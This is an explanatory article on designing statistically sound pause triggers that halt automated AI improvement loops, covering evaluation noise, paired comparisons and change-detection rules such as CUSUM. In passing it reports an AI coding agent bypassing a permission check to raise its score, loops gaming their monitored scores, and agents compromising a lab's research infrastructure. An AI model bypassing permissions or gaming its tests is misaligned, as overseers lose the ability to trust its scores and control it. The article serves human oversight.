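# Statistically sound pause triggers for automated AI improvement loops

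## Improvement loops, monitored scores and the idea of a pause trigger

An improvement loop is an automated process that repeatedly proposes a change to an AI system, tests the changed version, and keeps or discards it. Such loops can run for hundreds of rounds with little human review. If a change damages an ability that the loop's own test does not cover, the damage stays in the system and later changes build on it. A pause trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that guards against this by halting the whole loop when accumulated test results cross a threshold.

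Designing such a rule is mostly a statistical problem. Test scores vary from day to day even when the system stays the same, so a sensitive rule will pause the loop when nothing is wrong, while an insensitive one will let real damage continue for weeks. Engineers have faced this trade-off in factory quality control for about a century. Much of their theory applies here, but not all of it, because an AI improvement loop can adapt to its tests, while goods on a production line do not adapt to inspection.

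### The propose, test and keep cycle

The current version of the system is the incumbent, and the changed version that might replace it is the candidate. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, break one round into three steps. An updater generates a set of possible changes to the current state Sₜ, which includes the model's parameters and the memories, tools and workflows around the model. A selection step uses an evaluator to pick one change, Δₜ. A commit step then applies it, giving Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ). Whether Sₜ₊₁ is better or safer than Sₜ depends on how well the evaluator judges the possible changes.

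The simplest working example is autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. The explainer *karpathy/autoresearch* describes how an AI agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and computes its validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. If this number falls, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it reverts the edit and tries something else. Fortune (2026) describes a two-day run in which the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Because the agent judged edits by this number alone, it would have kept an edit that lowered the number but did harm elsewhere.

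Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a loop with more parts in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code, rewrites its own program while the underlying model stays frozen. Each new agent then attempts a set of benchmark programming tasks. The loop archives every agent that still runs and can still edit code, not only the top scorers, and it picks parents for later rounds from that archive, with a preference for high scorers. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, rose from 20% to 50%.

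On the way to that result, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A rule that halted the loop at the first poor candidate would have prevented that progress. However, when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that every round built on the latest agent, a single poor modification made later gains harder to reach. They also ran the loop on Python tasks alone. The resulting agent was slightly better at Python and worse at other programming languages than the one from a loop run on all of them, though still well ahead of the starting agent. Because a loop improves the abilities it measures, anyone who cares about other abilities has to measure those too.

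In later systems, the boundary between rounds is less clear. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes Live-SWE-agent among the newer designs. This agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Such a system may not produce a distinct series of versions to compare, so its operators have to decide when to take a snapshot and test it.

### How far AI development runs on its own

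At the leading companies, people still choose the goals and the scoring. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. People also still decided what to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

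Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026. It also describes a small improvement loop that the company runs with every new model. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times code that trains a small AI model, trying to make it run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended trial, a team of Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the floor and ceiling of performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. Humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

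The main outside estimate comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that scores on a composite of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to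 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that such gains are in tasks whose answers a computer can check. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from unpublished conference papers and had to design and run their own studies. The agents handled the technical setup well enough but did not adjust when an approach had plainly failed. This is a fair objection to forecasts of fully automated research, but it matters much less here because improvement loops already run on work that is scored automatically. Human attention is becoming scarce in that work too, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),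 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### A pause trigger as a stopping time

A checkpoint is a version of the system that the operators run through the monitoring tests, and each checkpoint counts as one time step for the trigger. The tests are grouped into task suites. A task suite is a set of items that yields one monitored score, such as coding accuracy or the rate of refusing harmful requests.

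Xₜ is the list of all suite scores at checkpoint t, and T is the checkpoint at which the trigger halts the loop. T has to be a stopping time in the sense of probability theory, which means that for every t, it must be possible to tell from the scores X₁, …, Xₜ alone whether T = t. "Halt at the first checkpoint where the coding score is below 76%" qualifies, but "Halt just before the coding score starts its long slide" does not, because nobody can recognise the start of a slide until later scores come in. Operators can easily defeat the purpose of this requirement by looking at a bad score and only then debating whether that suite should count. They are then not following a rule, and no one can work out how often they will stop the loop by mistake. OpenAI halted part of its training in July 2026 after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, but people, not a trigger, made that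 decision in response to the incident.

An acceptance gate, unlike a pause trigger, determines only whether one candidate replaces the incumbent, and the loop continues either way. Even a statistically careful gate can let bad changes through. When Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The rest would have passed, and only a later check on the whole system could have found them. In Gong and colleagues' terms, a gate applies to a single update, whereas a trigger applies to the trajectory of many updates.

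Testers also look at the results of a pre-release test only once, while a trigger checks for problems repeatedly. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of failing a perfectly sound system. Many companies would accept that risk for a single decision. But if they ran the test afresh every day on the same unchanging system, it would more likely than not fail the system at least once in the first fourteen days.

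The null hypothesis is the possibility that a test is meant to rule out, which here is that the system has not got worse on any suite. A regression is a real fall in the system's performance on some kind of task, as distinct from a fall in its measured score. A false alarm is an alarm raised when no regression has occurred, and a missed regression is one that doesn't trigger an alarm. In a loop that keeps testing, a miss is rarely final, because each new checkpoint gives another chance to detect the regression. A miss is therefore best measured by its detection delay, the number of checkpoints between the regression and the alarm.

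The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true value. For a suite of n pass/fail items and a true pass rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n) if the items are an independent random sample from a large pool.

### Fifty suites a day

The running example is an improvement loop whose operators test one checkpoint a day on 50 task suites. For each suite, they draw 400 fresh pass/fail items every day from a large pool, and the system's true pass rate on each suite is 80%. That makes 20,000 items a day. By comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its most promising agents on only 200 tasks.

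The standard error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If nothing has changed, the suite's score will fall between 78% and 82% on roughly two days in three, and between 76% and 84% on about 19 days in 20.

A simple rule is to pause whenever any suite scores more than two standard errors below its known level, which here means below 76%. If all 50 suites are healthy and independent, this rule still has about a 68% chance of triggering a pause each time they are scored. Scores closely follow a normal distribution at this sample size, so each healthy suite has a 0.0228 chance of scoring below 76% and a 0.9772 chance of staying above it. The chance that all 50 stay above it is 0.9772⁵⁰, or about 0.32.

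The rule thus raises a false alarm at about 68% of checkpoints. On average, the loop would run for a day and a half before a false alarm stopped it, and its chance of running for a week without one would be about 3 in 10,000. The 68% figure assumes that the 50 scores are independent. If they all moved in perfect step, the rate would be 2.3%, the same as for a single suite. Independence is the natural assumption in this example because separate random draws of items produce separate sampling errors.

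False alarms are frequent, and operators learn so little from an alarm about whether anything is wrong that they will soon stop looking. Suppose the true pass rate on one suite drops from 80% to 78%. That suite now falls below the 76% line about one day in six, but the chance of an alarm somewhere among the 50 suites rises only from 68% to about 73%.

Lowering the line doesn't help much either. At 72%, four standard errors below the known level, false alarms occur less than once a year. But the suite that has dropped to 78% crosses that line on only about one day in 500, so the regression could easily go undetected for the rest of the project.

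### Noise, many tests, slow decline and gaming

These figures already show two difficulties, noise and the number of tests. More items reduce the noise, but the operators would need four times as many, or 80,000 a day, to halve the standard error. More suites cover more abilities, but each adds another chance of a false alarm at every checkpoint. With 50 healthy suites, the obvious rule flags 1.1 of them a day on average. The example also understates the operators' difficulties, because it includes only the noise from drawing items at random and treats the true starting level as known.

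Slow decline is harder to see. Suppose the system's pass rate on one suite falls by a tenth of a percentage point a day because each accepted change lowers it slightly. The difference between two consecutive daily scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, 28 times the daily loss, so comparing today's score with yesterday's will almost never reveal the decline. Yet after 50 days the pass rate has fallen from 80% to 75%. Gong and colleagues describe a safety version of the same process, in which successive updates weaken a previously reliable constraint even as task performance improves. Whether a trigger can catch such a decline depends on what it compares each checkpoint with and whether it accumulates evidence over time.

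Gaming violates an assumption behind every calculation so far, that a score equals the true pass rate plus random error. An improvement loop selects changes that raise scores, and some of these changes don't make the system better. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check to get past an obstacle, earns a high task score, and stores the trick as a reusable skill. The monitored score then holds steady or rises while the property that the operators care about gets worse. Drawing more items does not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

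## How much of a score change is noise

The standard error of 2 points in the running example comes from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), which holds only if each item is an independent draw from the pool, the grader marks correctly, and the tests run on the same computing set-up every day. Real test suites often break all of these conditions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the relevant statistics to language-model testing, and most later work builds on it. It starts by treating the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of items that the testers might have used.

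### The draw of items and the model's own randomness

A language model normally chooses its words with some randomness, so it may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let xᵢ be the share of attempts on which the system would pass item i. A score can then come out low because the draw contained more hard items than usual, or because the system was unlucky on the items it got. Miller shows that the two variances add. With n items and K attempts at each, the standard error is

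√((V + W/K)/n),

where V is the variance of xᵢ across items and W is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), the variance of a single attempt. For pass/fail items, V + W = p(1 − p). With one attempt per item, the familiar formula therefore already includes the model's randomness. Further attempts shrink only the W term.

How much they help depends on the split between V and W. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated this split from more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. When two models attempted the same items, the models' own randomness usually contributed more noise than the draw of items. The per-item pass rates roughly followed a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, for which V and W are equal. In the running example, each would be 0.08, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points from the items and 1.4 from the model. Because variances add, the total standard error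 is 2 points.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the model's part of the noise directly. The study ran three models in two agent programs, at two settings each, ten times on the same 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. One configuration averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as Wang's distribution predicts for 500 items. These agents are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the noise shrinks as pass rates approach 100%.

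Setting the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero did not remove the noise in these experiments. Rounding errors in the hardware vary with how the server groups requests, and one changed word early on can lead an agent to take different actions. In two runs at temperature zero, the same model produced 93 identical tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged. It searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and only the second run fixed the bug. Changing the temperature can also change the ability being tested, as when one model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because it can turn W, which repeated attempts average away, into V, which they don't.

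The normal distribution behind these calculations is an approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known pass rates and found that, with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The approximation is worst near 0% and 100%, and operators hope their safety suites will score close to 100%. If a system refuses all 400 harmful requests in a suite, the estimated standard error is zero, so a pause threshold set two standard errors below the score would halt the loop at the first failure. The Wilson interval, one alternative Bowyer and colleagues recommend, puts the true refusal rate between about 99% and 100%.

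### Items that share a source

Many suites contain several questions about one passage, several variants of one template, or several bugs from one code repository. A system that misreads the passage will probably miss all of its questions, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. If each source supplies m items, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two items from the same source, the standard error becomes

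√(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The quantity 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, which survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. It can be large. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, was three times the naive one.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from each template. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, ρ was 0.74, and a naive 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. On SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are code repositories, ρ was typically below 0.04, but 40 tasks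 from two repositories still gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random.

Suppose the 400 items in a suite of the running example come from 40 sources, ten from each, with a ρ of 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, and the standard error rises from 2 points to 3.3. A healthy suite then falls below the 76% line on about 12% of days, instead of the 2.3% its operators expect. Drawing on more sources reduces the standard error, while adding items from the same sources helps little. Operators also need to know ρ, and they cannot estimate it well from a suite with few sources. For automated pipelines, Qiu suggests estimating it from the item-level results of earlier versions, which a loop accumulates anyway.

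### Graders and computing environments

Graders sometimes fail good answers and pass bad ones, and both mistakes make a real score drop harder to detect. Suppose a grader passes a share s of the good answers and a share f of the bad ones. A true pass rate p then becomes a measured rate q = ps + (1 − p)f, and a true drop of 2 points becomes a measured drop of 2(s − f) points. With s = 95% and f = 10%, a system with a true pass rate of 80% scores 78%, and the 2-point drop shrinks to 1.7. If the grader's mistakes are independent from item to item, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), with no extra term for grader error. But because the measured drop is smaller, a test that needs 2,500 items with a perfect grader needs about 3,700 with this one.

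When the grader is a language model, it can give the same answer different grades. Testers can measure this variation by having it grade the same answers repeatedly, as in *Elo-Evolve* (2026), where a model rated each of 1,086 pieces of creative writing five times. Repetition does not correct consistent mistakes, which may come from the test items themselves. OpenAI's audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. If results on the broken tasks are unrelated to ability, a 2-point drop on the sound tasks lowers the overall score by only 1.4 points.

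The computing environment matters most for agents, which install software and run programs during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Crashes and similar failures fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%, which explains only part of the gain. Extra resources, up to three times the specified amount, prevented crashes but left the score unchanged within noise, since most of the crashing attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could use memory-intensive methods, and the score rose by almost 4 points. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts at each, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

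Such a shift moves the whole score at once, so adding items does not average it out. If the environment varies from day to day with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n + τ²). With τ at 1 point, the standard error is 2.2 points for 400 items and still 1.1 points for 10,000. The same shift is also likely to affect many suites at once, which undermines the assumption that their errors are independent. Missing items can also distort the score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. If a system at 80% would have failed all 23 missing problems, leaving them out raises its score to 84%.

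Since τ does not shrink with n, operators have to hold the environment constant or at least record when it changes. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and they now number versions by what has to be redone after each change. New tasks, prompts or resource limits require rerunning every system, while a corrected grader only requires regrading the old answers. A loop's operators need a similar policy, because the old scores no longer serve as a baseline after a change that requires reruns.

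### Comparing two versions on the same items

Much of this noise cancels when two versions attempt the same items under the same conditions, because a hard item is usually hard for both. Miller recommends analysing the differences item by item, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test whether a model has been damaged.

Each item gets the value −1 if only the old version passes it, +1 if only the new version does, and 0 if the versions agree. The average of these values is the difference between the two scores. The disagreement rate d is the share of items that exactly one version passes, and δ is the true difference in pass rates. The square of an item's value is 1 when the versions disagree and 0 when they agree, so the mean of the squares is d and the variance of the values is d − δ². With n items, the standard error of the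 difference is √((d − δ²)/n). For a 2-point drop, δ² is only 0.0004, so √(d/n) is close enough.

Only the items on which the two versions disagree help show which is better. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. With 400 items and a disagreement rate of 10%, there will be about 40 disagreements. The old version has to win at least 26 of them, a net loss of 3 points for the new one, before the result is significant at the 5% level. This is a one-sided form of McNemar's test, and because it uses exact coin-toss probabilities, it avoids the small-sample problem described by Bowyer and colleagues. Kübler and colleagues applied it to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after compressing part of its computation. The model had lost only 0.79 points across several benchmarks, but chance would produce disagreements this lopsided less than twice in 100,000 tries.

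The number of items that a test needs is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × v/δ²,

where v is the variance per item. The value 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% on one side, and 0.842 is the extra margin for catching a real drop 80% of the time. For a drop from 80% to 78%, δ is 0.02. Against a known level v is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and in a paired comparison it is d.

| Comparison | Variance per item | Items to detect a 2-point drop | Smallest drop detectable with 400 items |
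|---|---|---|---|
| New version against a known level of 80% | 0.16 | about 2,500 | 5.0 points |
| Two versions, separate items for each | 0.32 | about 5,000 each | 7.0 points |
| Two versions, same items, 16% disagreement | 0.16 | about 2,500 | 5.0 points |
| Two versions, same items, 10% disagreement | 0.10 | about 1,550 | 3.9 points |

The running example's 400 daily items are therefore far too few for a single test to detect a 2-point drop reliably, with or without pairing.

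Whether 10% is a realistic disagreement rate depends on the system. Kübler and colleagues give it as typical for compressed models, which stay close to the original. Under Wang's less favourable rule of thumb, the paired variance is about p(1 − p), or 0.16 at a pass rate of 80%. On Wang's distribution, even two runs of an unchanged system would disagree on 16% of the items. Pairing then requires half as many items as separate draws, but just as many as a test against a known level. Repeated attempts can help here when good items are scarce and computing time is not. If the versions are nearly identical, four attempts at each of about 620 items are as informative as one attempt at each of 2,500.

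Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing items that are unlikely to change from pass to fail or back, and they cut one large benchmark by almost half with little loss of statistical power. That makes sense for checking a compressed model, but it is riskier in an improvement loop. A later change may break an ability that every earlier version had, and the items that would have shown this would already have been removed because their results had never changed.

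### The same items at every checkpoint

Few operators can draw 20,000 fresh items a day, and many benchmarks contain only a few hundred, so operators usually run the same items at every checkpoint. Candidates may adapt to the reused items, but reuse makes a trigger less reliable even if they don't.

Suppose each of the 50 suites draws its 400 items once and keeps them. If a suite happened to get slightly harder items than the pool average, all its scores are too low by the same amount. On Wang's distribution this offset is typically 1.4 points. Only the model's own randomness, also typically 1.4 points, is new each day. The correlation between any two scores of an unchanged system is V/(V + W), which here is 0.5.

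A rule that assumes fresh items now has the wrong false-alarm rate on almost every suite. Averaged over all the sets of items the operators might have drawn, a healthy suite still falls below 76% on 2.3% of days. But a suite whose items are 2.8 points too hard falls below 76% one day in five, and one whose items are 1.4 points too easy does so about once in 40 years. After a real 2-point drop, the easier suite falls below 76% on only about one day in 125, compared with one day in six with fresh items.

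Confirming an alarm with a second test is also less useful when the items are fixed. If a healthy suite scored below the line yesterday, its chance of doing so again today is 2.3% with fresh items but about 18% with fixed items, because yesterday's low score was a sign that the fixed items are hard.

An operator can just as easily make this mistake by underestimating the noise. An unchanged system's daily scores on fixed items vary by 1.4 points, and the operator may take that for the whole standard error. A threshold two such standard errors below 80% is 77.2%, which has an average false-alarm rate of 8%. Wang makes the same objection to judging progress from a training curve, which plots a model's score on one fixed test during training. The curve shows the model's randomness but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

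Replacing the assumed 80% with the starting version's own score on the same items cancels the offset. One run of the starting version is not enough, because the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2 points, and any luck in the starting version's run becomes a new permanent offset. Averaging ten runs of the starting version lowers the standard error to 1.5 points and removes most of that offset. More runs can't fix gaps in what the items cover. If the loop damages an ability that none of the 400 items requires, the fixed suite will never detect it, whereas fresh draws would eventually include some items that require it.

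### Agents that learn while they are tested

Some improvement loops change the system during the test, which makes it harder to tell what counts as noise. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write notes after each task and consult them in later ones. They tested two note-taking methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three web-browsing benchmarks totaling about 2,000 tasks. They ran each experiment three times, and on two of the benchmarks they also shuffled the tasks into two other orders.

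On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst of three runs without notes were 4.4 points apart. With ReasoningBank the gap was 7.8 points. Across benchmarks and methods, the standard deviation between runs was higher with notes in 17 of 24 comparisons, and more than 50% higher in 11 of them. But three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation. Even if the notes had no effect on the spread, chance alone would produce an increase of more than 50% in seven or eight of the 24 comparisons, so the evidence that note-taking adds variance is only suggestive. Ye and colleagues did find a plausible mechanism. When a map website was slow to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with a geometric formula instead. In runs where this trick entered the notes early, the agent retrieved it repeatedly.

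Task order had a larger effect. On the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the average score by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.23), but lowered it by 4.5 points when they were shuffled. Giving the note-writing model the grading criteria, error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss.

For a pause trigger, only part of the spread between such runs counts as measurement noise. If the notes mislead the agent in the run that the operators are monitoring, the system has become worse and an alarm is correct. The noise that causes false alarms is the variation between repeated tests of one frozen version, with its notes locked so that testing cannot change them.

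The mix of tasks also needs to stay constant. WebArena's usual order runs roughly from easy to hard. Ye and colleagues plotted the pass rate over a moving window of 30 tasks for the agent without notes, which did not change during the run. In two of their three plots, the pass rate started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about 150 tasks. A trigger based on that average would have halted the loop because the tasks got harder.

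## False alarms against detection delay on one task

Once operators know how noisy a suite is, they can work out how quickly a trigger can react to a fall in its pass rate. This section uses one suite from the running example, with 400 fresh items for every checkpoint, a constant task mix and environment, and a known normal pass rate of 80% with a standard error of 2 points. At some unknown checkpoint, the pass rate may fall and stay down. Detecting such a fall quickly, with few false alarms, is a problem statisticians call quickest change detection. They have worked on it since Walter Shewhart introduced control charts in the 1920s.

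Let zₜ = (80 − score)/2, the number of standard errors by which the score at checkpoint t falls below 80%. While the system is healthy, zₜ is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A 2-point drop raises the mean to 1, and a 1-point drop raises it to ½.

### Average run length and two measures of delay

As before, T is the checkpoint at which the alarm sounds. The average run length (ARL) is E∞[T], the expected number of checkpoints before a false alarm when nothing ever changes. Operators set a minimum ARL, γ, based on how harmful a needless pause would be. Here γ is 1,000, or nearly three years of daily checkpoints.

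With an ARL of 1,000, the first false alarm comes after 1,000 checkpoints on average, but it can come much sooner. According to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution for the usual detection rules. The chance of a false alarm is therefore about 10% in the first 100 checkpoints and about 50% in the first 693. Any rule with a finite ARL will eventually raise a false alarm.

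A stricter standard limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, for instance to 5%. But Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time the system has been healthy, so no single figure bounds it. A limit on the ARL avoids this problem.

Let ν be the last checkpoint before the regression. The delay is T − ν, so an alarm at the first bad checkpoint has a delay of 1. Its average depends on when the regression happens and on the scores that came before. The statistician Moshe Pollak proposed taking the worst date and averaging over the earlier scores:

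sup_ν E_ν[T − ν | T > ν].

Here E_ν is the expected value when the regression follows checkpoint ν, and "sup" means the largest value over all ν. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, had earlier proposed taking the worst earlier scores as well:

sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν].

The "ess sup" is the largest value over all histories, ignoring any set of histories with probability zero. The term (T − ν)⁺ counts a premature alarm as a delay of zero.

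Lorden's criterion can be relevant to an improvement loop, although it looks too pessimistic because regressions do not normally occur at the least convenient moment. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes George Moustakides's interpretation, in which Lorden's criterion measures the delay when an adversary who sees the scores chooses when the change happens, while Pollak's measures the delay when the adversary cannot see them. Even without an adversary, if past scores influence which changes the loop makes, the operators can't assume that the timing of a regression is unrelated to those scores.

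### Shewhart's chart

A Shewhart chart uses only the latest score. With the traditional three-standard-error limit, the alarm sounds when zₜ reaches 3, at a score of 74% or less. A healthy suite scores that low with probability 0.00135, so the ARL is 1/0.00135, or 741 checkpoints. After a 2-point drop, the limit is two standard errors away, so the probability rises to 0.0228 and the average delay is 44 checkpoints. After a 1-point drop, the average delay is 161 checkpoints.

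*Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, from the software company JMP, gives similar figures for a chart that also reacts to unusually high scores. That chart has an ARL of 370 and delays of 44 and 155 checkpoints. To reach an ARL of 1,000 with the one-sided chart, the operators would have to lower the limit to 73.8%, which would increase the delays to 55 and 208 checkpoints.

These delays are long because the chart uses only the latest score. Ten scores of 77% in a row would not trigger an alarm, even though their average is almost five standard errors below normal and would leave little doubt that something had changed.

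### CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive scores. The natural measure of that evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities of a score x before and after the regression. The ratio is positive when the score is more probable after a regression than before it, and negative when the score is less probable. For a drop of θ standard errors, the ratio equals θzₜ − θ²/2. A 2-point drop has θ = 1, so each checkpoint contributes zₜ − ½, or (79 − score)/2. Any score below 79%, the midpoint between 80% and 78%, is therefore evidence of a regression.

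CUSUM is a running total of this evidence that restarts from zero whenever it would become negative:

W₀ = 0, Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − ½).

The alarm sounds when Wₜ reaches a threshold. On a healthy system, each checkpoint lowers the total by ½ on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After a 2-point drop, each checkpoint raises it by ½ on average. Without the restart at zero, a long healthy period would build up a large negative total, and a regression would have to cancel all of it before the alarm could sound. Quality engineers use the same recursion without mentioning likelihoods. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises subtracting half the shift one wants to detect, measured in standard deviations.

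The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which dates from the 1960s, uses the likelihood ratio itself, Λₜ = exp(zₜ − ½):

R₀ = 0, Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁)Λₜ.

The checkpoint where the regression began is unknown, so both statistics use the product of the likelihood ratios from k to t for every possible starting checkpoint k. Rₜ is the sum of these products. The CUSUM statistic Wₜ is the logarithm of the largest product, or zero if that logarithm is negative.

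The sum R gives a short proof that a Shiryaev–Roberts alarm with threshold γ has an ARL of at least γ. On a healthy system, Λₜ averages exactly 1, because averaging f₁/f₀ over f₀ gives the total probability under f₁. The recursion therefore raises the expected value of R by 1 at each checkpoint, so E∞[Rₜ] = t. This equality also holds at the alarm time T, so E∞[R_T] = E∞[T]. Since R_T is at least γ, so is E∞[T], which is the ARL. The largest product can't exceed the sum of all the products, so a CUSUM with threshold log γ never sounds before the Shiryaev–Roberts alarm, and its ARL is also at least γ.

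The following scores are invented for a system whose true pass rate falls from 80% to 78% after day 6. With γ = 1,000, the thresholds are log 1,000 = 6.9 for CUSUM and 1,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts.

| Day | Score (%) | Evidence, (79 − score)/2 | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 78.5 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 80.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 77.5 | +0.75 | 0.75 | 4.9 |
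| 5 | 82.0 | −1.50 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 79.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 77.0 | +1.00 | 1.00 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 78.5 | +0.25 | 1.25 | 11 |
| 9 | 75.5 | +1.75 | 3.00 | 69 |
| 10 | 79.0 | 0 | 3.00 | 70 |
| 11 | 77.5 | +0.75 | 3.75 | 151 |
| 12 | 80.0 | −0.50 | 3.25 | 92 |
| 13 | 76.5 | +1.25 | 4.50 | 325 |
| 14 | 78.0 | +0.50 | 5.00 | 538 |
| 15 | 76.0 | +1.50 | 6.50 | 2,417 (alarm) |
| 16 | 78.0 | +0.50 | 7.00 (alarm) | |

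The delays are nine checkpoints for Shiryaev–Roberts and ten for CUSUM. No score came near 74%, so the Shewhart chart would have raised no alarm in this period.

A threshold of log γ guarantees an ARL of at least γ, but it is higher than necessary. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated run lengths for normally distributed data by solving integral equations. Their results imply that a CUSUM designed for a 2-point drop has an ARL of more than 6,000 with a threshold of 6.9 (log 1,000), and that a threshold of 5.1 is enough for an ARL of 1,000. In the table below, each CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rule is designed for the size of drop it is evaluated on, and the delays are worst-case averages.

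| Rule | ARL | Delay after a 2-point drop | Delay after a 1-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limit at 74% | 741 | 44 | 161 |
| Shewhart, limit at 73.8% | 1,000 | 55 | 208 |
| CUSUM, calibrated threshold | 1,000 | 10.3 | 30.6 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, calibrated threshold | 1,000 | 11.1 | 34.1 |
| CUSUM, threshold log 1,000 | about 6,300 (2-point design) or 14,000 (1-point design) | about 14 | about 51 |

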